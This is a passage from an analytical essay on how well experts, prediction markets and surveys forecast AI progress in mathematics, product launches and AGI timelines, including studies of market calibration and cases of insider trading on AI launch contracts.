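Traders' forecasts were not clearly better than the experts', although most of the traders' questions required more than a proof and few people bet on them. In July 2025 the price on Manifold's *Will Artificial Intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem before 2030?* was 31%, compared with LEAP's 20%. Manifold's *Will AI solve one of 129 major mathematical conjectures before year X?* used a Wikipedia list that includes the Riemann hypothesis. In December 2025 traders put the chance of AI proving one of these before 2027 at 13%. By April 2026, before the summer's results, they had raised it to 29%.

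In February 2026, traders on Manifold's *Will a Human or AI model solve the Riemann hypothesis by 2028?* put the chance of no proof at 75%. The total volume was under 300 units of play money, and a proof had to appear in a prestigious journal to count. Manifold's *OpenAI discovers the first proof of the Riemann Hypothesis before 2027?* stood at 5% in December 2025. People who bet against OpenAI were right only because Alpöge worked for Anthropic.

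By June 2026, seventeen forecasters had answered Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024). They gave a 26.5% chance of this happening before 2030 and a median date of December 2035. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) points out that OpenAI's paper acknowledges mathematicians and AI models working together, so its Navier–Stokes result might not count as the work of an AI "operating independently".

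The closest real-money contract was on when the Clay institute would next award a Millennium Prize. Solflare's *When will the next Millennium Prize be awarded?* gives Kalshi's prices in June 2026 as 3% for an award before 2027, 13% before 2028 and 38% before 2030. The first two were probably too high, even though all three look low after the autumn's results. The institute waits at least two years after a solution is published, so an award before 2028 required a solution published by the end of 2025, and there was none. The contract also excludes disproofs, so its holders could dispute whether a prize for Navier–Stokes counts.

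Traders did expect AI to solve some open problems. On 27 March 2026, according to PredictMarketCap (2026), Kalshi's prices implied a 73% chance that before 2027 AI would solve at least one problem from an Epoch AI collection of unsolved problems. The implied chance was 40% for a solution before July and 71% for one before October. The prices therefore implied a 52% chance (31/60) of a first solution in July through September if there had been none before July, but only a 7% chance (2/29) in October through December if there had been none before October. Such a drop is hard to explain, so the prices deserve only moderate trust.

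### Expecting the slower trend to return

Todd blames many of his early misses on assuming a rate of progress halfway between the pre-2024 rate and the faster one since. This explains much of the error on benchmarks and time horizons, where the median expert's forecast matched METR's long-run rate.

The speed-up explains much less of the error in mathematics. Suppose that all the forecasters assumed the old rate of progress, which was about half the new one on Epoch AI's capabilities index, and that doubling the rate halves the wait. A straight line between LEAP's 20% for 2030 and 60% for 2040 reaches 50% around 2038, about 13 years after the survey. Halving the wait moves this to 2032. The same correction moves the researchers' date from 2054 to 2039. Navier–Stokes was solved in 2026, so even a forecast that correctly assumed the faster trend could have been many years too late.

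### Reading scores on a plain scale

Todd's second explanation is that he misread the size of changes in benchmark scores. He had not fully appreciated that a rise from 2% to 4% is as large a step as one from 10% to 20%, not one from 10% to 12%. A common way to compare such steps is with log-odds. For a score p,

log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

| Rise in score | Gain in percentage points | Gain in log-odds |
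|---|---|---|
| 2% to 4% | 2 | 0.71 |
| 10% to 12% | 2 | 0.20 |
| 10% to 20% | 10 | 0.81 |

In log-odds, the rise from 2% to 4% is 3.5 times as large as the rise from 10% to 12%, and nearly as large as the rise from 10% to 20%.

The reason for using this scale is a simple model of test-taking. If a model has ability a and a problem has difficulty d, let its chance of success be

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(d − a))

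The log-odds of success are then a − d, so they rise in a straight line if ability grows steadily. The success rate rises slowly at first, then quickly through the middle, and flattens near 100%. Real benchmarks mix easy and hard problems and contain some faulty ones, so the line is only roughly straight.

FrontierMath shows how much the scale matters. The best score went from 2% to 24% with o3 in December 2024, and to 40.7% by the end of 2025. Someone could have extended the past year's trend to the end of 2026 in four ways:

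| Start of the trend | Plain scale | Log-odds scale |
|---|---|---|
| 24%, after o3 | 57% | 60% |
| 2%, before o3 | 79% | 96% |

The actual score had reached 94% by September. A log-odds scale gives the closest forecast, but only when the trend includes the jump from o3. Treating o3 as a one-off would have made the forecast far too low on either scale. The choice of starting point changed the forecast by 22 or 36 percentage points, compared with 3 or 17 for the choice of scale.

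LEAP's experts expected slow progress on both scales. Murphy and colleagues report that the experts' median forecast for FrontierMath was 75% by 2030. Rising to that from 24% at the end of 2024 would mean a gain of about 0.4 a year in log-odds. The actual gain was about 0.8 in 2025 and 3.1 in the first nine months of 2026.

The same model may explain why nobody could predict the famous results by watching attempts on those problems, because an observer would see only failures through most of the rise in ability that leads to a solution. If a problem's difficulty is 8 units above a language model's ability, the language model has about a 1 in 3,000 chance of solving it. Adding 3 units of ability, roughly the gain on FrontierMath in 2026, raises the chance to only 1 in 150. Another 3 units raise it to 12%, and 3 more to 73%.

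The Riemann hypothesis was a similar case. In August 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude had made an advance on the distribution of prime numbers, which is the subject of the hypothesis. Scientific American wrote in *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* that the hypothesis was "no closer to being solved than it was a week ago". OpenAI's October results included a weakened version of the hypothesis. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Tim Santens wrote that he had considered this weakened version "complete science fiction". The full proof came six weeks after the October results.

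### Out-of-date starting points

Some respondents began from numbers that were already wrong, such as the old revenue figure in the AI Digest survey. When LEAP asked about the share of American working hours in which people use generative AI, the organizers also gave respondents an outdated figure, 2%, from an early version of a study. Murphy and colleagues now use 4.1%, the middle of the range in a later version.

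How much a low starting figure lowered the forecasts depends on how people reasoned. The median expert forecast was 18% by 2030. Someone who reached 18% by multiplying the starting figure of 2% by nine would have forecast 37% from the corrected figure, while someone who added 16 percentage points would have forecast only 20%. A low starting figure does not always make a forecast too low, however. Some people in the AI Digest survey used an old score for software repairs, and the median forecast on that question was still too high.

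Many LEAP respondents with low forecasts for the Millennium problems had no starting score to work from, so they used history instead. Mathematicians had solved one of the problems in 25 years. If that means a 4% chance each year, the chance of another solution is about 9% by the end of 2027 and 20% by the end of 2030. The experts' medians were 10% and 20%. They may have reached these numbers in other ways, but their near-term forecasts were about what one would expect if mathematicians kept working at their old pace and AI helped with the next problem they solved. The same rate gives 46% by 2040, so the experts' median of 60% does allow for some effect from AI.

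The prize rules may also have lowered the forecasts. Many of the same respondents argued that the two-year wait made 2027 and 2030 almost impossible, whatever AI could do. For anyone who thought the question required an award, the wait was a good reason to give a low forecast for 2027 but a weaker one for 2030, because a solution published in 2028 could still have won in time.

### From set problems to open ones

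Forecasters also doubted that success on problems with known answers would carry over to problems that nobody had solved. One mathematician on LEAP's panel contrasted the Olympiad, where gifted pupils spend an afternoon on problems that known techniques can solve, with Millennium problems that "can consume entire careers without a solution". Todd also expected a larger gap between difficult set problems and "genuinely novel insights".

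The doubt was reasonable in 2025. Benchmark designers choose problems that somebody has solved, so a suitable method exists, and the model may have seen similar problems in training. Another LEAP respondent argued that AI could get new results by applying known techniques, but only results that top mathematicians would find very easy.

By mid-2026 plenty of evidence went against this view. In May OpenAI disproved the unit distance conjecture, a geometry question open since 1946, and within a week people had adapted the technique to disprove another major conjecture, according to The Decoder. Thirty mathematicians met at Harvard in June to grade AI systems' answers to ten research problems. Johnson, in *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor*, reports that four systems between them passed seven. In July Alpöge used Claude Fable 5 to settle the Jacobian conjecture, a well-known problem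 about polynomials, Fortune (2026) reported.

OpenAI's October release suggests that the sceptics were wrong to think that applying known techniques could only produce easy results. The mathematician Roman Sauer told Proofs and Prompts that one of his favourite tricks, borrowed from a distant part of mathematics, appeared in the solutions to two completely different problems. He called the solutions "deeply creative". The LEAP respondent was therefore partly right that AI applies known techniques. The models also didn't mostly search for counterexamples, which made up only 21% of the 372 results, according to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026).

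Forecasters may also have pictured a single model working on a single problem. OpenAI posed about 4,000 problems to get its 372 results, of which it counts 63% as full solutions. By that count, it fully solved only about 6% of the problems, but each result cost very roughly $100 to $1,000 in computing, so a company can afford thousands of failures. It can also spend heavily on one problem. Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026) reports that the Navier–Stokes agents worked for 88 hours, at a cost of at least $10 million. With ten thousand agents, that is equivalent to one agent working for about 100 years. Nobody seeking the prize money would spend ten times that amount to win it, so a forecast based on what mathematicians normally do would have missed an effort on this scale.

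A proof checker such as Lean makes this kind of search practical because it can check a proof of a new theorem as easily as a proof of an old one, without an answer key. People still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem. Leech and colleagues found that 42% of the October results had a complete Lean proof, and that OpenAI had already withdrawn three of the others or their companions in the release.

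Some people did expect AI to move from solving set problems to solving open ones. When Epoch AI released its pilot collection of unsolved problems, it wrote on its *FrontierMath* page that AI would likely soon solve problems that no human had. But even close observers expected progress to be patchy. The headline of Epoch AI's interview with Daniel Litt, who later conceded his bet on mathematics papers, was that AI's mathematical abilities could be "jagged" for a long time. That description still fits a model that fails on more than nine problems in ten, but it was wrong to assume that the most famous problems would be among the failures.

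This explanation best accounts for how far the mathematics forecasts fell short. It also explains why the same people could be nearly right about FrontierMath for 2025 but badly wrong about what mathematicians would be reading a year later.

### Expecting companies to stay quiet

The AI Digest respondents who expected companies not to disclose high hacking scores may have given low odds on OpenAI's risk ratings for the same reason. Epoch AI thinks this can explain only a small part of the result, because the argument applied equally to hacking and autonomy, where the median respondent correctly expected higher ratings.

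The argument hardly applies to mathematics, since a company that solves a famous problem has good reason to announce it. But keeping models private probably did contribute to the low forecasts. OpenAI's agents ran on a model that was not available to the public, so outsiders who judged AI by the models they could use were judging older systems.

Companies also gave hints that many people discounted. LEAP respondents with high forecasts often cited a January 2025 statement by Google DeepMind's chief executive that the company was "close to solving" a Millennium problem, later identified as Navier–Stokes, within a year or a year and a half. Respondents with low forecasts mostly ignored or dismissed such statements. One cited the president of the Clay institute, who said in June 2025 that AI was "very far away" from saying anything serious about the problems. The DeepMind statement was wrong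 about which company would succeed and a few months too early, but it was much closer to the truth than the Clay president's. Discounting it was still understandable, since company leaders had been too optimistic about how soon AI would write most code.

### One error or several?

LEAP's experts, superforecasters and members of the public gave similar answers on the Millennium problems, and so did the different kinds of experts. If they agreed because they all relied on the same history and made the same assumption about open problems, their agreement does not make the forecast more reliable.

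The outcomes were also correlated. If the six remaining problems had been unrelated and equally hard, a 20% chance of at least one solution by 2030 would have meant about a 3.7% chance for each, and less than a 2% chance of two or more. Two were solved within eleven weeks. This is much more likely to have happened because the same advances in training and proof checking helped with both than because forecasters were unlucky twice. djbinder's 32 solved problems likewise mostly reflect a single forecasting error.

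That failure was not universal. A quarter of LEAP's experts gave at least a 50% chance of a solution by 2030, while another quarter gave 10% or less. A reader who saw only the median of 20% could have missed how widely the experts disagreed and how many of them thought a solution was fairly likely.

People were also too sure of themselves. Nicholas Carlini, a computer scientist, asked readers of his blog for ranges they were 90% confident would contain the right answer. On one question, about how AI would rank in a programming contest, the ranges were so narrow and scattered that at most half could be right, whatever the result. He found the same overconfidence on every question. Overconfidence explains why so many results surprised people, but not why the surprises in mathematics were all in one direction.

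Forecasts of benchmarks and time horizons were probably wrong because forecasters expected progress to slow down. In mathematics, they also believed that open problems needed something the models lacked. Revenue forecasts missed for separate reasons, including the old starting figure and how quickly customers bought the new products. A general belief that AI would progress slowly can't explain every miss, because forecasters overestimated both public concern about AI and progress on software repairs.

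## How far can market prices about AI be trusted?

Two large studies from 2026 measured how closely prediction-market prices match outcomes, but neither reports separate results for AI, so readers have to infer the accuracy of AI prices from markets on other subjects. Another problem, which weather markets don't have, is that some of the people who can bet on an AI launch work for the company that sets the date.

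### What 70 cents has meant

Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, tested calibration with 353 million trades on 429,000 Kalshi and Polymarket contracts, up to the end of 2025. Le wanted to know whether it depends on the subject and on how long a contract still has to run. For each combination, Le fitted the equation

log-odds of the outcome = a + b × log-odds of the price

If a is 0 and b is 1, prices match frequencies. If b is above 1, prices are too close to 50 cents, so likely events happen more often than their prices imply and unlikely ones less often. If b is below 1, prices are too extreme. The table applies Le's values of b for Kalshi to a price of 70 cents. The figures are approximate because they leave out a.

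| Subject | 12–24 hours before settlement | 2 days to a week before | More than a month before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 78% | 83% | 81% |
| Sports | 71% | 71% | 81% |
| Crypto | 70% | 72% | 76% |
| Finance | 70% | 71% | 73% |
| Weather | 68% | 73% | 76% |
| Entertainment | 68% | 71% | 69% |

Between 12 and 24 hours before settlement, a price of 70 cents meant a probability close to 70% on every subject except politics. Weather prices became too extreme nearer settlement, and in the final hour 70 cents meant only about 64%. Political prices were too close to 50 cents at almost every stage, and Le found the same on Polymarket. More than a month before settlement, prices on most other subjects were also too close to 50 cents. The average b for contracts that far from settlement is 1.32, at which a price of 70 cents means about 75% and a price of 10 cents means about 5%.

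The individual figures are less certain than they look, because thousands of trades can depend on the same event. Le accounted for this and found that roughly half of the variation in b between combinations was noise.

In Kalshi's political markets, prices were less accurate in large trades than in small ones, with b at 1.74 for trades of more than 100 contracts and 1.19 for trades of a single contract. The effect did not replicate on Polymarket, and Le found no such gap in most other subjects. Still, the Kalshi result counts against assuming that people who bet more money know more.

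None of the six subjects is technology. Le put Polymarket's markets on technology launches under "Other", with celebrity events and internet jokes, and did not analyse that group. Le's statistical model also predicted poorly for subjects it had not been fitted to, so nobody can use it to calculate a correction for AI market prices.

Prices of AI contracts could plausibly behave like those of political or sports contracts. Le suggests that political prices stay near 50 cents because traders with strong opposing convictions bet against each other, while sports prices are accurate because scores and injuries are public. People have strong convictions about AI, but they also regularly get public clues about the next model. A price of 70 cents a few days before a deadline means a probability of about 83% if AI prices behave like political ones, and about 71% if they behave like sports prices.

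It would take about 60 unrelated contracts at that price to distinguish the two. With 60 contracts and a true rate of 71%, the standard error is

√(0.71 × 0.29 / 60) ≈ 0.059

so the gap of 12 points is about two standard errors. Asterisk found only some dozens of AI markets at every price combined, and many of them are related. A single launch upset two of the "best model" forecasts for 2026.

### Cheap contracts on unlikely events

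The second study comes closer to AI. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2026), in *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets*, looked for favourite-longshot bias, the tendency of betting prices to be too high for unlikely outcomes and too low for likely ones. They used 588 million Polymarket trades from November 2022 to March 2026 to calculate what each purchase would have earned if held until settlement.

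Purchases below 10 cents lost about 19% of the money spent on them, while purchases at 90 cents or more earned 0.8%. But the result for cheap contracts depends on how one averages. They lost 6.3% if every contract counts equally, and gained 4.1% if related contracts are grouped into events and every event counts equally. Returns on longshots tended to be worse in events with many contracts and in events where people spent the most on longshots.

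In the market on OpenAI's release day in December 2025, at least 23 of the 24 contracts had to expire worthless. If the prices were right, the winning contract's gain would make up for the losses on the others. But people who overpay by a cent or two for contracts on several unlikely days will lose money on average.

Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe include a technology category, which accounts for about 1% of purchases and $260 million. Longshots in this category lost 20.7% with every contract counted equally and 18.9% with all the money pooled, though the uncertainty range for the second figure runs from a 42% loss to a 4% gain. Favourites earned about 0.8% by either measure. These results are better evidence about AI than Le's figures for sport or politics, but they are still indirect because the category does not separate AI from other technology.

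The bias matters much more to a gambler than to someone who reads the price as a forecast. An average loss of 20% on contracts bought for 5 cents means that they pay out about 4% of the time, and an average gain of 0.8% on those bought for 95 cents means that they pay out about 96% of the time. In both cases the price is off by only about one percentage point.

### Why a wrong price can last

In theory, a wrong price attracts traders who profit by correcting it. But the costs can exceed the profit, especially when few people trade and the deadline is far away.

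Suppose an AI contract settles in a year. The best offer to buy "Yes" is 6 cents and the best offer to sell is 10, so the midpoint is 8 cents, an implied probability of 8%. A careful forecaster thinks the true chance is 3%. She can take the other side of the 6-cent offer by buying "No" for 94 cents. By the formula that Le gives for Kalshi, her fee per contract is

0.07 × 0.94 × 0.06 ≈ 0.4 cents

She pays 94.4 cents and expects to get back 97 on average, a profit of 2.6 cents, or about 2.8% for the year. If the exchange pays no interest and a savings account pays 4%, she could earn 3.8 cents on the same money without risk. She therefore does not bet, and the market price still implies a probability of 8%, more than twice her own estimate.

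With only a month to go, the savings account would earn about 0.3 cents and the bet would look attractive. But if the buyer at 6 cents wants only 100 contracts, the seller's total expected profit is $2.60, hardly enough to justify the time spent reading the rules. For the same reasons, an event with a 97% chance can stay priced at 92 cents. These obstacles would push the prices of distant events towards 50 cents, as Le found, but they cannot explain a price of 70 cents for an event with an 83% chance.

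Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe's results also suggest that costs only partly explain why longshots are overpriced. Bets on longshots lost money even in markets that charged no fee. They did no better in events where Polymarket lets traders use the same cash to back sales on several outcomes, although this should make it cheaper to correct a high price. These comparisons are between different events, so they cannot rule out that costs matter.

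Heavy trading does not guarantee a good price either. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe sorted longshot purchases by how much people had already traded the contract, and found that the most traded quarter lost 28.7% while the least traded quarter lost 4.1%. Volume can also be fake. They excluded 17.7% of accounts for buying mostly from a few other accounts, which can be a sign of people trading with themselves to make a market look active. But those accounts were responsible for only 3.9% of the money.

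Another problem is that one person can set the price when volume is low. A few GPT-6 contracts had days with less than $150 of trading. An impatient buyer in such a market accepts whatever price a seller asks, and that becomes the latest price. With every contract counted equally, longshot buyers who accepted a seller's price lost 31%, compared with 3.5% for those who made an offer and waited. Readers of a thinly traded AI contract should therefore check the best offers to buy and sell before relying on the last trade.

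### Bets before OpenAI's launches

A price can also be accurate because some traders already know the outcome. In the week before 11 December 2025, a few Polymarket accounts bet that OpenAI would release a new language model by 13 December. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on the 11th, and four of the accounts made over $13,000 between them, The Information reported. The bets look suspicious, but outsiders also had good reason to expect a launch that month, because the press had already written about Sam Altman's "code red".

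In February 2026 WIRED reported that OpenAI had fired an employee for using confidential information in connection with prediction markets. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, had told staff about the firing earlier in the year, according to the extract in Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*. WIRED called it the first confirmed case of a large technology company firing someone over such trades. OpenAI did not disclose the person's name or the bets, so no public evidence links the firing to GPT-5.2.

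WIRED also described an analysis by Unusual Whales, a company that sells financial data. The company searched Polymarket's public ledger for bets on OpenAI since March 2023 and flagged 77 positions in 60 wallets as suspected insider trades. A wallet is an account on the ledger, and one person can have several. The company's criteria included the wallet's age, its trading history and the size of the bet. The flagged positions covered the release dates of GPT-5, the video generator Sora and OpenAI's web browser.

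In the most striking case, 13 wallets with no trading history appeared in the 40 hours before the browser's launch and bet a total of $309,486 on the right outcome. In November 2023, two days after OpenAI's board removed Altman as chief executive, a new wallet bet that he would return. It won over $16,000 and never bet again.

These patterns are good reasons to investigate, but they do not prove that any employee leaked a launch. A fair test would also count the new wallets that made large bets on OpenAI and lost. If hundreds lost, it would not be surprising that some others won by luck.

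A study of bets on military events illustrates the difficulty. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective, a nonprofit, found 152 wallets that had won 97.2% of the time and made $8 million, according to inkl's *Polymarket faces fresh insider trading scrutiny* (2026). But the success rate was bound to be high, because the group had looked for wallets that opened, won a bet at long odds and then often disappeared. The group's co-founder, David Szakonyi, also cautioned that large traders and bots often copy unusual bets, so one informed purchase, or one that only looks informed, can produce a cluster of suspicious wallets.

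### The Google engineer

The best-documented case of alleged insider trading involves Google's search data. On 27 May 2026, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York charged Michele Spagnuolo, a Google software engineer who lived in Switzerland, with commodities fraud, wire fraud and money laundering (*Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading*). Prosecutors allege that he traded on Polymarket as "AlphaRaccoon", risked about $2.75 million between 15 October and 4 December 2025, and made about $1.2 million.

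The alleged bets were on Google's Year in Search, an annual list of what people looked up most. One was that the singer d4vd would be the most-searched person of 2025. Google put the engineer on leave and told Axios (*Google engineer charged in $1.2M Polymarket case*) that he had found the material with a tool open to all employees, but that betting on it was a serious breach of policy.

AlphaRaccoon also won over $150,000 in November 2025 by picking the exact day Google would launch Gemini 3, according to Gizmodo. The prosecutors' announcement does not mention that bet, and Gizmodo noted that it was much less lopsided than the search bets. The account reportedly got 22 of 23 search-ranking markets right, which is very hard to do by guessing. But many outsiders were trying to guess Gemini's launch date from public clues, and somebody was bound to pick the right day. The Gemini bet may have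 been informed too, but the case for that is much weaker.

On 2 September 2026, Spagnuolo's lawyers asked the court to dismiss the charges. WIRED's account in Slashdot's *Google Engineer Accused of Polymarket Insider Trading Says He Was Just Gambling* (2026) gives three arguments, none of them an outright denial that he used internal information.

The defence's broadest argument is that his bets were gambling, not swaps. A swap is a financial contract that US commodities law covers, and it can include a contract that depends on an event with economic consequences. The defence argues that if a bet on search rankings is a swap, so is a charity raffle. On 7 October, a Manhattan judge was considering a similar question in the case of Gannon Van Dyke, a former special forces soldier (Fisher, 2026, *Manhattan judge considers whether ex-special forces soldier's prediction market bet*). Prosecutors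 accuse Van Dyke of using classified information to bet on the removal of Venezuela's president, and he has pleaded not guilty. The prosecutors argue that such contracts "are inherently economic", despite what two appeals courts have said about event contracts (Tupikova, 2026, *DOJ Says the Green Beret's Maduro Contracts Are Swaps*).

Spagnuolo's lawyers also argue that US law does not apply to an Italian citizen who bet from Zurich on a platform closed to Americans. The government replies in part that the team that decides what Polymarket lists works mostly in New York, according to Law360's *Prediction Market Case Will Test US Insider Trading Reach*.

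The remaining argument is that the search data had no commercial value to Google. In 2025, an appeals court threw out the conviction of an OpenSea employee who had bought digital collectibles just before the online marketplace featured them on its homepage. The court held that confidential information counts as property under the wire fraud law only if it has commercial value to the company (Debevoise, *Polymarket Insider Trading Charges Illustrate DOJ and CFTC Prediction Markets Enforcement Strategy*, 2026).

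Someone who bet on a secret model launch would probably find two of these arguments harder to make. A new frontier model clearly has economic consequences, and its launch date is valuable to the company because rivals could time their own releases around it. The argument about geography would be just as strong for an employee in London or Zurich.

### What the rules forbid

When AlphaRaccoon's winnings became public in December 2025, Gizmodo wrote that there were no explicit rules for people trading on platforms like Polymarket. The authorities have since relied on general laws against fraud. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US regulator for such contracts, brought its own case against Spagnuolo on the same day as the prosecutors. Akin Gump's *DOJ and CFTC Bring New Insider Trading Cases in Prediction Markets* (2026) advises both private and public companies to review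 their controls on access to confidential information. Unlike the ban on insider trading in shares, the fraud laws can apply to a company with no listed shares.

Kalshi, a regulated US exchange, bans insider trading. In February 2026, it excluded a former candidate for governor of California and a video editor for the YouTube star MrBeast for breaking this rule, according to Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI*.

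Polymarket's chief executive, Shayne Coplan, had earlier praised his exchange for creating a "financial incentive to divulge information to the market". By May 2026 the company was stressing to Axios that it had worked closely with prosecutors on the Google case, and that it was the only prediction platform whose cooperation had led to insider trading charges in the United States.

OpenAI says its ban on staff using confidential information for personal gain covers prediction markets. Google also treats bets based on confidential information as a breach of its policies. The Information reported in December 2025 that more companies were extending their rules on share trading to cover these markets.

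Enforcement is uneven. Anyone can see suspicious bets on Polymarket's ledger, but it lists wallets, not people's names. Kalshi knows its customers' names, but outsiders can't search its accounts in the same way. An employee can also break the rules without betting, by telling a friend the date.

### Do insiders make prices better?

Some supporters of prediction markets think insiders are what make them useful. If a market exists to show the public how likely a launch is, someone who knows the date makes its price more accurate by betting. Gizmodo quotes a user on X who replied to complaints about AlphaRaccoon with "You want insider trading!"

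Some evidence suggests that informed traders make prices more accurate. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe cite research by Gómez-Cram and colleagues, who identified a small group of consistently skilled Polymarket traders and found that prices tended to be more accurate after this group traded. But skill is different from inside information, since a person who studies launch patterns carefully can improve prices without breaking a promise to an employer.

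Insiders also take their winnings from other traders, since one side's gains are the other side's losses, apart from fees and any rewards that the exchange pays. These losses discourage the people who keep a market going by leaving offers open for both buyers and sellers. A standard economic model, published by Lawrence Glosten and Paul Milgrom in 1985, describes this effect.

Suppose a trader leaves offers open on a contract that pays $1 if a launch happens, and the launch has a 50% chance. One order in ten comes from an insider who knows the answer, and everyone else buys or sells "Yes" at random. If the launch is coming, 55% of orders are to buy, made up of the insiders' 10% and half of the other 90%. If it isn't coming, 45% of orders are to buy. An order to buy should therefore raise the trader's estimate of the chance of a launch from 50% to 55%, and an order to sell should lower it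 to 45%. To avoid losing money on average, the trader must charge at least 55 cents for "Yes" and pay no more than 45 cents. If three orders in ten come from insiders, the limits are 65 and 35 cents.

Each order in this model moves the price towards the truth. But ordinary traders face a gap of 10 or 30 cents between the buying and selling prices, so many of them will leave. Insiders then make up a larger share of the remaining traders, which widens the gap further. A market full of insiders could become so expensive that few people trade until somebody leaks the answer.

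The public also learns little from these bets. The wallets that bet on OpenAI's browser appeared in the 40 hours before its launch, and the GPT-5.2 bets came in the final week before release. Knowing a launch date two days early is useful to a competitor or a journalist, but it reveals almost nothing about the pace of AI progress. An employee may know that a model comes out on Thursday without knowing what models will be able to do in 2028, so insiders improve the prices that matter least to long-term forecasts.

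Insiders can also make markets look better at forecasting than they are. If insiders correct a price in its last two days, a calibration test that uses prices from the day before settlement will show high accuracy. The test doesn't measure whether the price was any good three months earlier, when nobody knew the date.

Employers have their own reasons to object to insider betting. A bet can reveal a company's plans to its rivals, and the chance of a profit gives staff a motive to look through files they don't need for their work. An employee with influence over a launch could also bet against a deadline and then help delay it. There is no public evidence that anyone at an AI company has done this, but it would pay more in a bigger market, and a few people could decide the outcome of a contract on a model's name.

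On balance, the case for letting company insiders bet on AI launches is weak. The public learns slightly earlier what the company will soon announce anyway, and other traders lose money to the insiders. The case would be stronger for information that a company wants to hide for years, such as a dangerous failure in testing. Even then, going to a journalist or regulator, or using a whistleblower law, seems better than betting, because the public can't tell from a price what went wrong.

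### Reading a sudden jump

Roberts (2026) writes in *Prediction markets have sparked a golden age of insider trading* that such trading has reached unprecedented levels, so readers looking back at a sharp price rise before a launch may assume that someone had inside information. PredictMarketCap interpreted the 36-point rise it reported for DeepSeek V4 in March 2026 this way, although it listed the price as only 4.9%.

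Neither way of reconciling the two figures is good evidence of insider trading. If the contract rose 36 points and then fell back, the people who bought near the top had already lost most of their money, which would be unusual for insiders. If the rise was actually 36 per cent, the price went from about 3.6 cents to 4.9, a change that one small purchase can cause in a market with few trades.

Even after a rise to 4.9%, traders would have considered a release by the deadline very unlikely. By contrast, in March they already gave GPT-5.5 a 58% chance of meeting its April deadline, which it did. That forecast was right without a dramatic jump, and the price level was more informative than a reported change on another contract.

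Large price moves can also go the wrong way just before a launch. The day before OpenAI released GPT-6, Kalshi's price for it fell sharply in the morning and rebounded around midday. The morning's sellers were wrong but had traded as decisively as the midday buyers, so the rebound alone doesn't show that the buyers were remarkably well informed.

A fair test would collect every price jump of, say, 20 points or more in AI contracts, including jumps before launches that never happened, and compare the new prices with the outcomes. Some launches would miss their deadlines even if the jumps were fully justified.

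## Whose forecasts deserve weight on what comes next?

So far, people have only been able to score forecasts that reached a few years ahead. Long-term plans depend more on when AGI arrives, and nobody has a track record on that. Readers have to judge AGI forecasters indirectly, mostly by how they did on nearer-term questions, and must first find out what each forecaster means by AGI.

### The dates now on offer

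LEAP's spring 2026 survey also asked about AGI. The Forecasting Research Institute defined it as a commercially available AI system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional of 2025 on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation. The system must cost no more than five times as much as human labour, and more than half of LEAP's panellists must agree that it exists. The median expert gave AGI an 80% chance of arriving before 2100. If it does arrive, the median date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, with a median date of 2047.

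The experts' date of 2050 for AGI doesn't account for the 20% chance that it won't arrive this century. Multiplying the chances for each date by 80% gives 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so the overall chance passes 50% around 2057. These figures are rough because they combine separate medians.

The roughly 1,900 forecasters on Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* expect it much sooner. Their date in late 2026 was 15 April 2030. The rules, reprinted in a mirror market of the same name, require a single system that can pass as human in a two-hour conversation with judges who are trying to expose it. According to Longterm Wiki, the system also needs high scores on MMLU and on APPS, a set of programming problems, as well as robotic abilities, so an AI that could do all office work but couldn't control a robot would not count.

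AI Impacts' survey of October 2023 is older but much larger. Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, report the answers of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Their combined forecast was a 10% chance that unaided machines would outperform humans at every possible task by 2027, and a 50% chance by 2047. In the 2022 survey, the 50% date had been 2060.

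The AI Futures Project has by far the earliest dates. In the November 2026 *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. This means AI that a company would choose, with no human researchers, over a team of the world's best researchers with no AI. They also gave a 35–65% chance that before 2028 AI would beat top human experts at virtually all tasks and could automate all white-collar work. Their forecast is the main reason they give for wanting the industry to pause.

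| Forecasters | Date of forecast | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts | Spring 2026 | Beats 90th-percentile professionals at nearly all non-physical work | 2050, if before 2100 |
| LEAP superforecasters | Spring 2026 | Same | 2047, if before 2100 |
| Metaculus users | Late 2026 | Turing test, robotics and two benchmarks | April 2030 |
| AI researchers | October 2023 | Does every task better and more cheaply than people | 2047 |
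| AI Futures authors | November 2026 | Beats top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% chance before 2028 |

### Why AI Futures moved to 2027

AI Futures' dates have changed quickly. In the first months of 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median from late 2029 to mid-2028 for AI that a company would rather keep than its human software engineers, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). The August *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* made the dates only slightly earlier. At that point Kokotajlo, the most aggressive of the group, gave a 50% chance of a harder milestone, a superhuman AI researcher, before 2029.

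METR estimated that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled, mostly because of AI. Lifland and his co-authors take this to mean that AI is speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of their forecasting model gave less than a 4% chance of such a large effect by November.

They then used several methods to make new forecasts of when a superhuman AI researcher would arrive. Extending the recent growth in models' "research taste", their judgement about which experiments to run, gave July or September 2027. Extending the speed-up that staff report in their own work gave mid-2028. They also kept only the simulated futures from their full model in which AI had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7 by November 2026. The median date in those futures was February 2027, and it was later when they also required the simulations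 to match a smaller speed-up in May.

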